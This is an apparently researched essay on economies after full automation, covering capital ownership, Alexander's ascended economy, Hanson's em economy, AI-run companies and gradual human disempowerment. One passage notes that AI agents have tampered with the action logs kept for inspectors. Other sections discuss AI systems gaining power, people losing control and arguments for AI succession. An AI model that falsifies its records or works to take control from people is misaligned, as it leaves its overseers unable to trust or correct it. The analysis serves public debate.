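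Giving everyone equal shares would not keep ownership equal. If 100 people each start with 1% of all capital and one person's capital grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, she will own half of the total in about 460 years, as in the earlier example. Others might sell or spend their shares, leaving their children with nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore consider setting a minimum rate of spending for the rich and a maximum for people at risk of using up their capital.

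Imas expects governments to need several of these policies at once. Shares would give people some independence, and a guaranteed income would protect those whose shares did badly. Since output would be so much larger, redistributing a fairly small part of it could leave everyone better off than before. But a national scheme helps only that nation's residents, so a worker in Nigeria would get nothing from an American dividend. Trammell suggests that poor countries start buying into the AI supply chain now, through public investment funds or by helping their citizens buy shares.

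### Whether ownership would matter, and whether it would last

Ben Thompson doubts that any of this is necessary. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argues that machines able to do every job could supply everyone with food, clothing and any service they wanted, so it might not matter who owned the machines. He also notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, because people found new and better-paid work.

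But former farm workers found jobs that machines could not yet do, and under full automation any new jobs would have to be human-intrinsic. Thompson expects plenty of these, because he thinks people will always want human partners and compete to attract them, and that cheap AI art will make human art more desirable. He adds that if Trammell and Patel assume people will still envy the rich in a world of abundance, they must also assume people will still want each other's company. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to inequality. It doesn't help someone who has no income, because the owners of the machines that could feed her may choose not to use them for that.

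The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, makes that point against people who trust markets to solve the problem. Prices would fall and quality would improve, but people without enough capital would still starve. Unlike Trammell and Patel, he doesn't mind extreme inequality in itself. He would gladly live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and ageing had ended. He thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, but he worries that the very rich would turn their wealth into political power.

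Thompson's main objection is to Trammell and Patel's assumptions. If the law let AI systems own property, they would probably be the best investors, and the growth that makes one family dominant in Trammell and Patel's account would make the AI systems dominant instead. If the law didn't let them own property, it would be hard for them to do business. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such capable machines remaining under human control and under the property laws of 2025.

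Even if the machines stayed obedient, human owners could lose their property to other humans. Russian landowners held valid titles in 1917 and still lost their estates. Mowshowitz points out that a heavy wealth tax is a mild case of a government overriding property rights. A state strong enough to collect one from trillionaires could also take a pensioner's shares. She would have less power to stop it once the state no longer needed her work.

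## Scott Alexander's economy of companies without people

People could lose their place in an automated economy without anyone seizing their property, if owners replaced them one at a time to save money. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described how this might happen in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which discusses a book by the economist Robin Hanson. Many readers doubted it, so he defended it at more length in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*. In an **ascended economy**, economic activity has lost all connection with human purposes. Alexander credits Nick Land with inspiring the idea but warns that he may have misread Land.

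### The battery company

Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes technology will improve people's lives, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants the money or the batteries for some further reason.

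The owners then replace the inventor with a program that improves battery designs by trial and selection. Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits, so a company run for its shareholders could sensibly make all of them. After these changes, the company still serves drivers and shareholders.

Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm replaces the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between sites. Finally, Alexander supposes that every company is like this one. Automated banks lend to automated companies, which sell to one another, open mines, build roads and factories, and perhaps reach other planets. He calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

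Alexander worries that an economy could show all the signs of growth we see today with nobody left to benefit from it. This could happen without any machine malfunctioning or anyone intending it. In the book review, he supposed that no humans were left, because keeping them would be inefficient. He dropped that line from the later essay, where people may still be alive but have become irrelevant to most economic activity.

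He also argued in the review that most consumers are already companies, governments and other organisations. This is weak evidence that human customers are disappearing. A miller sells flour to a bakery, which sells bread to a supermarket, which sells it to people who eat it. Trade between companies becomes pointless in Alexander's sense only if the chain of sales never reaches a person.

### Steel and robots

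Alexander gives the example of a mining company that uses only robots and produces only steel, and a robot maker that uses only steel and produces only robots. Each accepts the other's product instead of money if the price is low enough, so they could keep trading and growing even if no one else wanted steel or robots. He admits that he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form a closed loop like this.

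Some invented numbers show how the small version would work. Suppose each robot yields 3 tonnes of steel a year, a new robot takes 2 tonnes to build, and a fifth of the robots wear out each year. In the first year, 100 robots produce 300 tonnes, which is enough for 150 new robots. Twenty old ones wear out, leaving 230. If the owners withdraw a fraction *w* of the steel for their own use and reinvest the rest, the number of robots is multiplied each year by

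0.8 + 1.5 × (1 − *w*)

With nothing withdrawn, the stock grows 2.3-fold a year. It shrinks only if the owners take more than about 87% of the steel.

| Share of steel withdrawn | Robots after ten years | Tonnes withdrawn in the first year | Tonnes withdrawn in the eleventh year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 414,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 8,000 | 150 | 12,000 |
| 80% | 259 | 240 | 622 |
| 86.7% | 100 | 260 | 260 |
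| 100% | 11 | 300 | 32 |

The loop in the top row has no consumers, but GDP includes new robots as investment, so statisticians would record growth of 130% a year at constant prices.

Real factories may be able to double faster than the robots in the top row, which take ten months. In a passage the review quotes, Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories need roughly one to three months to produce machines similar in quantity, variety and value to their own. But these factories rely on human workers and outside suppliers, and a real loop would also need ore, energy and computer chips. Hanson also mentions decades-old designs for systems that might copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months, but these were only sketches. So the loop is physically possible, but nobody has shown that a complete one could run without people.

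Whether this economy has a purpose depends on who has a claim to the surplus. Suppose people own both companies, reinvest all the steel for ten years, and then start withdrawing 86.7% of it. They will receive about 1.08 million tonnes a year from then on, instead of the 260 tonnes a year they could have taken from the start. The ten years without consumption were a form of saving for them. If instead nobody has the right to withdraw anything, or the only owner is a fund programmed to reinvest forever, the machines and growth figures are the same for those ten years, but nobody ever benefits from them.

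### Why companies should still serve people

Alexander raises two objections to his own idea. One is that a loop of companies that sell just to each other should arise only by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, because there was nobody else to sell to. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve a human want, directly or indirectly. A rich person could pay to set up a loop of steel and robot companies, but would have no reason to. Alexander's example of an accident is the pair of pricing programs that pushed the price of a biology book above $20 million.

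His other objection is that people are the shareholders of last resort. Even if companies own one another in a chain, the chain should still end with the people who made the original investments. Alexander adds "is this right?" in brackets, and he has reason to doubt it. People can sell their shares to an automated fund at a fair price, spend the money, and leave nothing to their children. If enough of them do this, the chain no longer ends with people.

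He also considers owners that were never human. A philanthropist might set up an automated charity to support research in mathematics and give it 0.1% of the world's wealth. Alexander expects that the economy would still overwhelmingly serve people, because the charity's influence would be proportional to its wealth.

That is true at first, but the charity's share need not stay at 0.1%. Suppose it reinvested everything, like the owner in the earlier example of unequal saving, while capital earned 30% a year and everyone else reinvested four-fifths. It would hold half of all capital after about 115 years with continuous compounding, or about 146 with annual compounding. A charity that spent its income on mathematicians would not grow this way, but one instructed to build up its funds first would, so owners that never consume are a danger even if they start very small.

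### A hundred layers between the mine and the customer

Alexander replies to his own objections that purposes may drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and each layer does something slightly different from what the next one needs, the mine's work could end up far from what anyone wants. If each layer keeps 99% of the purpose it receives, the share left after 100 layers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The result is very sensitive to this percentage, with about 90% left if each layer keeps 99.9% and only 0.6% if each keeps 95%.

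Errors don't have to multiply like this, because customers correct many of them. A battery maker that receives the wrong grade of steel can find another supplier. If 63% of the work in a supply chain did nothing for the final buyer, a rival chain that avoided the waste could sell the same battery for 37% of the cost. Errors in different directions can also cancel out. If each layer were off by one unit in a random direction, the typical error after 100 layers would be about 10 units, compared with 100 if every error went in the same direction.

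The danger is greater when companies err in the same direction. This could happen if every company used the same flawed AI model, or if they could all save money by polluting a river. Customers have no reason to switch suppliers over harm they neither see nor pay for.

Alexander's real example of drift comes from finance. People were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the ocean. He could not tell whose needs this served, or whether anything limits how much of an economy can be like that. The trading races on London's stock exchange suggest that this kind of waste is still small. But the firms in those races depend on investors who want to buy and sell shares. Without people as the final customers, competition would still remove companies that wasted steel, but nothing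 would steer the survivors towards what people want.

### Companies that own themselves

In 2016, Alexander's closest example of a company without people was the DAO, a leaderless investment fund on the Ethereum network that allocated money by its members' votes. He thought better AI could eventually run companies "controlled by nobody but themselves". He imagined a ride-hailing app that took payment in Bitcoin and kept a small cut of each fare to pay anyone who supplied the computing power it ran on. A government could arrest the programmer, but to destroy the company it would have to arrest every driver and passenger.

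American law does not recognise AI systems as persons, as AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to stop courts from changing this, but those laws don't address whether software may run a company, which is already a legal person. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would go further and bar AI systems from serving as company officers or directors.

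Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated, is considering the opposite course. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they write that Nay had found nothing in several states' laws that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They propose a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). It could own property, take on debt and sue in its own name. A state committee would choose which AICs to admit to a 30-month trial, and officials could suspend them.

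The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires an AIC to have a single owner other than itself, with a right to the profits. The owner must be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. Because that owner can be another company, several layers of companies could still separate an AIC from any person. The bill is not yet law and awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the law firm Fasken.

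Argentina's government has proposed something closer to Alexander's idea. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that President Javier Milei announced a "non-human corporation" in June 2026, as part of a bill to replace company law in force since 1972. AI agents could own and run such a company without shareholders, although a human would still have to answer for its debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A company without shareholders has nobody to pay its profits to, so people could share in them mainly through taxes. Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*, a critical column, describes those taxes as low under Milei's plan.

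Most criticism of the Delaware plan concerns liability. Suppose an AIC has $1 million and causes $10 million of damage. If its owner provided the required capital and committed no fraud or willful violation of the law, the victims could bear $9 million of the loss. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that Patibanda-Sanchez replied to such criticism by saying Delaware is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

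Fasken also describes the objection that fear of dismissal, disgrace or prison restrains human managers but would not restrain an AI. The AI would have to keep a log of its actions for inspectors, but AI agents have recently tampered with such records in other settings.

Governments may permit these companies even if few businesses need them. Company fees and taxes provide about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away. If one state or country refuses to register companies without people, another may accept them for the income.

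Alexander thought that regulating such companies would become the same problem as making AI safe. Companies already look for loopholes in the rules that limit their profits, and a superintelligent one would probably find them. If it were programmed to maximise shareholder value, its goal would not include keeping the shareholders alive. He did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought a superintelligence still in a laboratory would probably transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

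### Whether production without consumers would collapse

Some critics think an economy without human consumers would fail before it got far. *The Autofac Era*, an online forecast named after a Philip K. Dick story about self-replicating factories, assumes that only people want things, so AI systems that are merely tools would have no reason to produce anything nobody wants. If most people lost their incomes, demand would disappear and the economy would collapse, so governments would pay everyone a basic income to keep them buying. In the comments, its author adds that parts of an economy that have come to serve only themselves have historically collapsed, and that people have called them bubbles.

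One reader replies that the owners' spending and investment can keep an economy going, as Alex Imas said about an economy without wages. Factories would make palaces and rockets instead of ordinary cars and houses. The reply is correct, so people without incomes can't rely on the rich needing them as customers.

Another reader argues that demand need not be human, because an AI system that sought to expand its control would keep buying machines and weapons. A commenter on Alexander's essay similarly observed that an ascended economy has outputs, which other parts of the economy consume. In *When AIs become consumers*, the writer Douglas Rushkoff says that wealthy people and corporations don't need to care what species their workers and customers belong to, as long as somebody works and buys. *The Autofac Era* also allows for exceptions, including tools that keep producing after their customers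 have gone and AI that has its own motives. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what kind of AI people will build.

The steel loop is likely to collapse like a bubble if people still have a claim on its surplus, but much less likely to in the case that worried Alexander, where they don't. Past bubbles burst because human investors wanted to sell and couldn't find anyone willing to pay the price they expected. Similarly, if people owned shares in the steel loop and discovered that nobody could turn its steel into anything they wanted, they would stop reinvesting and the loop would shrink. If nobody can sell or withdraw anything, a loss of confidence can't stop the loop, and a robot that takes 2 tonnes of steel to build still yields 3 tonnes a year.

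### Who would gain from an ascended economy

People who kept their shares could become extremely rich, at least for a time. Alexander points out that the economy could grow much faster than the population, until a few billion people owned more productive power than they could sensibly use. He imagines them ordering water from glaciers on Pluto. If governments or charities gave every citizen a few shares, people who had never invested would gain too.

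People who were alive but owned nothing would be in the position of the tenants in the earlier land example. They would have no wages, dividends or votes in the company. That outcome fails any standard that gives weight to the worst off, to what people can do, or to their control over their own lives.

If no people were left and the machines felt and wanted nothing, the utilitarian sum of welfare would be zero however large the economy became. The economy would still be Pareto efficient, as any outcome is when there is nobody to make better or worse off. Only someone who thinks growth or complexity is good in itself could prefer a larger economy of this kind to a smaller one.

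The verdict could change if the machines had good lives. Alexander thought that even software copies of human minds might end up drugged and edited until they could think only about work, and he saw almost no interesting difference between that and an economy of robots. Hanson disagrees in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*. He notes that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, and he sees no reason why minds devoted to work should have no value. He also doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive, since breaks restore people and a wandering mind notices hidden problems. His reply makes it more plausible that a competitive economy of copied human minds could contain good lives, but it gives no reason to think that a program for designing batteries has a life at all.

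## Robin Hanson's economy of emulated minds

An economy that ran entirely on software could still be full of people, in a sense, if the software consisted of emulations, or ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. To make an em, engineers would scan a brain, record its cells and their connections, and run a model of them on a computer. A good enough model would respond to sights and sounds much as the original person would, so employers could hire it.

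In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers will learn to emulate human minds cheaply within about a century, before anyone writes other software as capable as a person. He tries to forecast what would happen under light regulation and says he isn't recommending it.

### Why wages would fall to the cost of a computer

Suppose a year of hardware, energy and cooling for one em costs 100, and contract lawyers earn 1,000 a year. An em lawyer could borrow 100 to start a copy of herself, which would have all her skills from its first day. The copy could repay the loan, have almost 900 left, and then start a copy of its own. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, until another copy would not cover its costs or would not think its life worth living on its earnings.

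Hanson (1994) points out in *If Uploads Come First* that even if most em lawyers refuse to copy themselves for such low pay, one who accepts can supply the whole market, so the wage falls to near the lowest that any competent em lawyer will take. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson explains that training adds little to the wage because its cost is divided among all the trained copies. A course that costs 1 million adds only 1 to the cost of each of a million copies. He expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which is far less than it costs to sustain a human body.

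Hanson argues that places with a minimum wage or legal limits on copying would lose business to places without them, and that enforcing such laws would require heavy surveillance because employers could hide copies.

Labour's share of income would rise in this economy, because ems are workers and factories can make them as fast as other capital. Statisticians who counted ems as workers would record the opposite of the long decline in America's labour share, even though biological humans earned nothing.

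### How big and how fast

Hanson expects many billions of ems, and perhaps trillions, in a few hot cities packed with computers and cooling pipes. A typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a human and work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. The economy would double about every month, growing to about 4,000 times its size in a year. The era might last only a year or two, which most ems would experience as millennia.

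The estimate of a monthly doubling time is based partly on how quickly factories can reproduce their own machines and partly on history. Growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and another jump of similar size would mean a doubling time of between a week and a month.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, calls this the book's craziest claim in a review for Econlib (2016). He expects planning laws, scarce materials and tasks that ems do badly to slow growth. Hanson replied that earlier eras had overcome their obstacles too. Caplan answered in a second Econlib post (2016) that monthly doubling would mean overcoming new obstacles ever faster. He puts the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at most, even if ems arrive.

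Caplan is right that the evidence is thin, since two past jumps in growth are a tiny sample and the time a factory takes to copy itself leaves out mines, power stations and permits. But wages could fall even if the economy didn't double every month. They would fall as long as someone could pay for another copy of a mind whenever a copy earned more than it cost.

### Rich humans and humans with nothing

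Humans own everything at the start, so as a group they could live on their investments. Hanson expects their share of all wealth to fall while the amount rises fast. If the economy doubled monthly for a year and the human share fell from 100% to 1%, people would be about 41 times as rich as before. According to Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Hanson and Caplan agree that humans would stay well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to cover their upkeep. Caplan objects to Hanson calling these humans marginal, because they would be like shareholders in a car company who don't assemble the cars themselves.

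People with nothing to sell but their labour would not share in this. Hanson told io9 that they might or might not get charity from other humans, and that charity from ems might be an offer to become an em. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that everyone should have assets or insurance beforehand, because the change could take just five years once it began. Supporting everyone would be cheap if governments could still collect taxes. If the economy doubled every month for a year, a 0.1% tax would then raise about four times what the whole world produces now.

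The owners' wealth would also depend on ems respecting their property. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the chance would be about 40% per human year, because ems live so fast. His figure implies about 100 em generations per human year. At Hanson's typical speed, ems experience 1,000 years per human year, so if a generation lasted 25 of those years, there would be 40 generations and the chance would be about 18%. The risk might also fall over time if laws that had survived many generations were harder to overturn.

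Hanson offers only "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave humans alone, as workers today leave pensioners alone. Ems would rely on the same courts and contracts as humans, and retired ems would be just as easy to rob. Caplan isn't worried, but only because he thinks employers would choose docile people to copy.

### Whether the ems would have good lives

Hanson argues that ems would be glad to exist. Most would be copies of about a thousand people who love their work and are exceptionally good at it. They would live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, dirt or disease. These surroundings would cost little compared with running a mind. Ems would also remember agreeing to their jobs before they were copied. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson concludes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em".

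Caplan agrees that employers would select ems for their work, but in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he calls it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion, because employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that love, friendship and office politics help people work together, so competition need not remove them. That is plausible for managers and negotiators, but less so for a copy that exists for one afternoon to check a contract.

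Scott Alexander concedes in his Slate Star Codex review that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects anyway, because he values more than contentment. The capability approach supports his objection, since an em selected to want only work may have little real freedom to live differently, however satisfied she is.

Ems' satisfaction may also be a poor guide to their welfare. Alexander describes a scheme in which one em is always on holiday. Every morning her employer makes 1,000 copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays. Suppose an hour of holiday is worth 1 to her and an hour of this work is worth −0.1. The original's holiday adds 24 a day, while the copies' work subtracts 2,400. Yet every copy could truthfully say that her life so far had been wonderful.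 Hanson's evidence has the same weakness, because he expects most ems to remember plenty of recent leisure although most of them work hard most of the time.

Employers would have a strong reason to delete copies. An em who works for 8 hours and rests for 16 needs hardware for 24 hours, but a copy who works for 8 hours and then ends needs only a third as much. Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. He thinks a spur would see her end as choosing not to remember the day, rather than as death. Alexander replies that whether she is right hardly matters to the economy, because employers will copy the people who think this way and ignore everyone else.

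Whether a spur is the same person as her original affects whether the economy is good. If she is, she loses a day's memories when the spur ends, but if copying creates a new person, each shift ends in a death. On the total view, the difference doesn't matter if another copy has equally good hours in her place, but it does matter to anyone who thinks death is bad for the person who dies. A spur's consent doesn't settle whether the arrangement is good, since she exists only because her original was the sort of person who would consent.

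Ems might also be forced to work. Hanson doubts that slavery would be common, because ems who earn little more than their upkeep leave an owner hardly any profit, and he thinks threats of pain work badly for jobs that require thought. Caplan replies that the research behind this claim studied workers who could quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution, and they built a bomb quickly. An employer who ran thousands of copies of the same mind would also know exactly how much each could do and could punish any that did less. The Soviet example shows that competition alone would not rule out terror, though one example can't show that terror works in general.

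In Alexander's worst case, employers would not need threats, because they could control the reward centres in their workers' brains and make the workers want only the task in front of them. He considers this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least wish to be free.

All of this assumes that ems are conscious. Hanson mostly avoids the question, though he wrote in 1994 that an em must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original brain. Its behaviour therefore can't settle the matter, because it would insist that it was conscious either way. One of Caplan's readers suggested that engineers could keep the intellect and remove self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this and leave the rest working. Because ems closely copy a brain, they have a better claim to consciousness than a program that merely talks like a person. But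 if they felt nothing, their economy would be no better than Alexander's loop of steel and robots, except for its human owners.

### A trillion lives worth a little

The em economy could be an example of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living outweigh any number of very good ones.

The table uses invented numbers, with zero for a neutral life. In each row that includes humans, there are 8 billion of them.

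| | Welfare of each human | Welfare of each em | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 50 | No ems | 400 billion |
| A trillion ems, humans rich | 60 | 0.5 | 980 billion |
| A trillion ems, humans extinct | No humans | 0.5 | 500 billion |
| A trillion ems, humans rich | 60 | −0.5 | −20 billion |

On the total view, the third row is better than the first, even though everyone now alive has died and no em has a life even a fiftieth as good as theirs. The ranking is also very sensitive to how well the ems live, since taking one point from each em's life would make the best row the worst. If welfare depends on experienced time, fast minds would raise the stakes further, because a billion ems running at 1,000 times human speed would together experience a trillion years in one calendar year.

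Hanson's mechanism could push real lives towards the zero point. In his 1994 version, an em agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, so wages could fall until the least demanding worker found life only just worth living. The price of hardware might stop the fall sooner. If 100 a year pays for both a mind and a pleasant virtual home, an em who earns only that much could still live well above zero. Hanson expects this outcome, so he would deny that his economy illustrates the repugnant conclusion.

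Some philosophers avoid Parfit's conclusion by subtracting a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If that level is 1, today's world scores 392 billion and the third row scores −500 billion. But this method implies that creating someone with a life worth 0.5, which she is glad to have, makes the world worse. Others accept the conclusion and argue that people underestimate how good a life barely worth living would be.

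Hanson's own values are close to the total view. According to a third Econlib (2016) post, Caplan asked him to rate possible futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a world where humans never build AI and eventually die out naturally, 5 to a world that reaches the em era, and 4.9 to one that reaches it but loses all biological humans a year later. On these scores, human extinction would remove only a thirtieth of the value that the ems add. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even infinitely many ems would not make up for it. Hanson answered that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm when the total is huge, and that it is strange for moral value to depend on which atoms a mind is made of.

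On a person-affecting view, almost everything depends on the humans who already exist. They gain 10 points each in both the second and fourth rows and lose everything in the third. The second and fourth rows are therefore equally good on this view, unless it includes an exception for bad lives. The 10-point gain is an average, and the em economy could be a disaster for people without assets even if every em were happy. If the few people whose brains were scanned survive as their copies, what happens to those copies also counts.

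### Machine successors that are not copies of people

Hanson chose ems because he thought other kinds of AI were centuries away. The AI researchers he asked typically told him that their fields had come 5% to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. AI has advanced much faster since then, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Alexander had expected other kinds of AI to come first, because engineers built cars without copying muscles and aeroplanes without copying birds.

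The argument about wages also applies to these machines. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than the railways and other physical capital they would work with, which would push wages down. Hanson's argument about welfare applies less easily, because he expects ems to enjoy life for the same reasons people do.

Some people would welcome such machines as humanity's heirs anyway. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable. In his view, no authority can make the whole world agree on how to run things, and researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain the most resources and power over time. He suggests that people could regard these beings as their offspring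 and be proud of them. Hanson similarly asks readers to see the world from the point of view of their em descendants before disowning them.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He doesn't think every powerful AI would qualify, so his argument gives people a reason to delay building one until they know how to tell whether it would.

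Nobody currently knows how to tell whether a machine feels anything. A machine trained on human writing could describe joy convincingly without feeling it, and Faggella's conditions are useful only if someone can check them before handing over power. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson gives a more general reason for optimism. He judges that competition has produced animal and human lives that were, on average, worth living. Even if he is right, those animals and humans had brains in which pleasure and pain guided behaviour, and machines built differently might compete just as well without either.

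Sutton's argument from inevitability has the same gap as the accelerationists' argument from physics, since a process can be unstoppable and still be bad. The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because parents usually expect their children to outlive them, but most would object if their children displaced them while they were still alive.

A successor's wonderful life would not by itself justify replacing anyone, because machines and people could both exist. On the total view, the case for replacement depends on what else could use the resources that people consume. If the land and energy that support one person with a life worth 50 could instead run 200 machines with lives worth 1 each, the total view favours the machines by 150. On a person-affecting view, that exchange would harm the person and benefit no one, since the machines would lose nothing if they never existed.

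## An economy that stops depending on people

People might also give machines control of their future without judging the machines worthy of it, or even deciding to do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through ordinary choices by companies, governments and consumers, even if every machine did what its operators asked. As machines replaced people in the economy, the state and culture, people would lose influence over all three.

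### The argument in six claims

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. One reason they do so is that people make choices, for example by voting and by buying one product rather than another. The other is that nothing runs without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative.
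3. If machines do the work instead, the second of these protections disappears and people's choices also count for less.
4. Where companies or governments already profit from harming people, AI would help them do it more effectively.
5. A failure in one system spreads to the others, because wealth can buy political influence and political influence can create wealth.
6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect events. In the end they might not even be able to feed themselves.

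People easily overlook the protection they get from being needed as workers, because no society has ever been without it. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey, and a tax office needs clerks who turn up. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". That is too strong as a general rule, because an employer's need for workers protects them mainly when they can refuse to work. American cotton planters needed the people they enslaved and still treated them appallingly.

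### Why employers would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures to replace people, the most familiar of which is competition. A law firm that keeps its human researchers will lose clients to a cheaper rival that has replaced its own, even if the partners at both firms would rather employ people.

Software is also easy to copy. A hospital that needs another radiologist may have to wait years for one to finish training, but once a program can read scans, the hospital can start a second copy the same day.

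Governments regulate and tax human work more heavily than software. Suppose a clerk earns 100 and payroll taxes add 20. Software that costs 110 is more expensive than the clerk's wage, but the employer saves 10 by buying it instead of employing the clerk.

The last pressure comes from expectations. If students think software will soon do accountancy, fewer will train for it, and firms that can't find accountants will have to buy the software. The forecast could come true even if the software is worse than the accountants would have been.

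A government could weaken the third pressure by taxing software and labour in the same way, and the fourth by paying for training. Competition and copying would be harder to resist, because a country that restricted them would pay more than its rivals for the same work.

People may lose influence before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If people in those teams let the AI make the judgements, their work may reflect human values less well than work by people alone, but still win because it is faster or cheaper.

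### How one loss leads to another

The first people to adopt AI would gain from it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, describes a scenario in which politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers and a financial firm's trading programs beat its human rivals. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI and see the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Officials might no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Neither the board nor the officials would really be making the decisions, even though the AI had not disobeyed anyone.

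People can now use one system to correct another. If companies stop hiring, voters can demand that the government tax them, and if the government ignores voters, campaigners can turn public opinion against it. But companies that had replaced their workers could spend the savings on lobbying, and on media that made the resulting laws popular. A government that depended on taxes from those companies would have little reason to resist them. If AI also produced most of the news, films and companionship that people enjoyed, it would shape what they wanted as voters and customers, and their choices would be a much weaker check on the companies that ran the AI.

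Each of these links is plausible, and lobbying already works this way. The argument is qualitative, though, so it doesn't show whether the links are strong enough for one loss to cause the others.

### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In **relative disempowerment**, people's share of the economy shrinks but they may consume more than ever. In **absolute disempowerment**, they struggle to meet even their basic needs.

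Household consumption is now about 70% of output. If that share fell to 1% overnight, output would have to grow 70-fold before people could consume as much as they do today. That would take about 45 years at 10% annual growth and more than two centuries at 2%.

A slower fall in people's share would be much less harmful. In the table, output grows by 10% a year and the share falls at a steady rate from 70% to 1%.

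| Time the fall takes | Output at the end | People's consumption at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 20 years | 673 | 6.7 |
| 45 years | 7,289 | 73 |
| 90 years | 531,000 | 5,310 |

In the bottom row, people are 76 times as rich as they were, although their share has fallen as far as in the top row. Duvenaud expects the early years to feel comfortable for the average person because almost everything would become cheaper and better. He thinks the frightening phase would come later, when the economy had doubled so many times that land or power was scarce again.

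Rising land prices could make even the recovery in the third row misleading. The table measures consumption at constant prices, but under the assumptions of the earlier land example, rent rises as fast as output. Output in that row has grown about 73-fold while people's income has hardly changed, so land that used to take 10% of their income would now cost about seven times their entire income. Further growth would not help while their share stayed at 1%, because rent would rise as fast as their income. Energy might stay cheap for longer, since companies can build more power stations, but power stations need land and materials too.

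People who owned their land could keep it for as long as the law let them, but Duvenaud is not sure that it would. He imagines ten or a hundred people living on an acre that could instead power computers running millions of simulated minds. Others might come to see using the land for so few people as "criminally decadent".

Whether relative loss alone makes people worse off depends on the standard. If everyone shares in the gains of the bottom row, the change is a Pareto improvement, total welfare rises and the worst-off person gains. The result is mixed by a capability standard, because people could buy far more but might be unable to influence political decisions. People have clearly lost something if the standard is control over their own lives. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI managing a society of happy people. Someone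 who cares only about welfare would not object to that society if it lasted.

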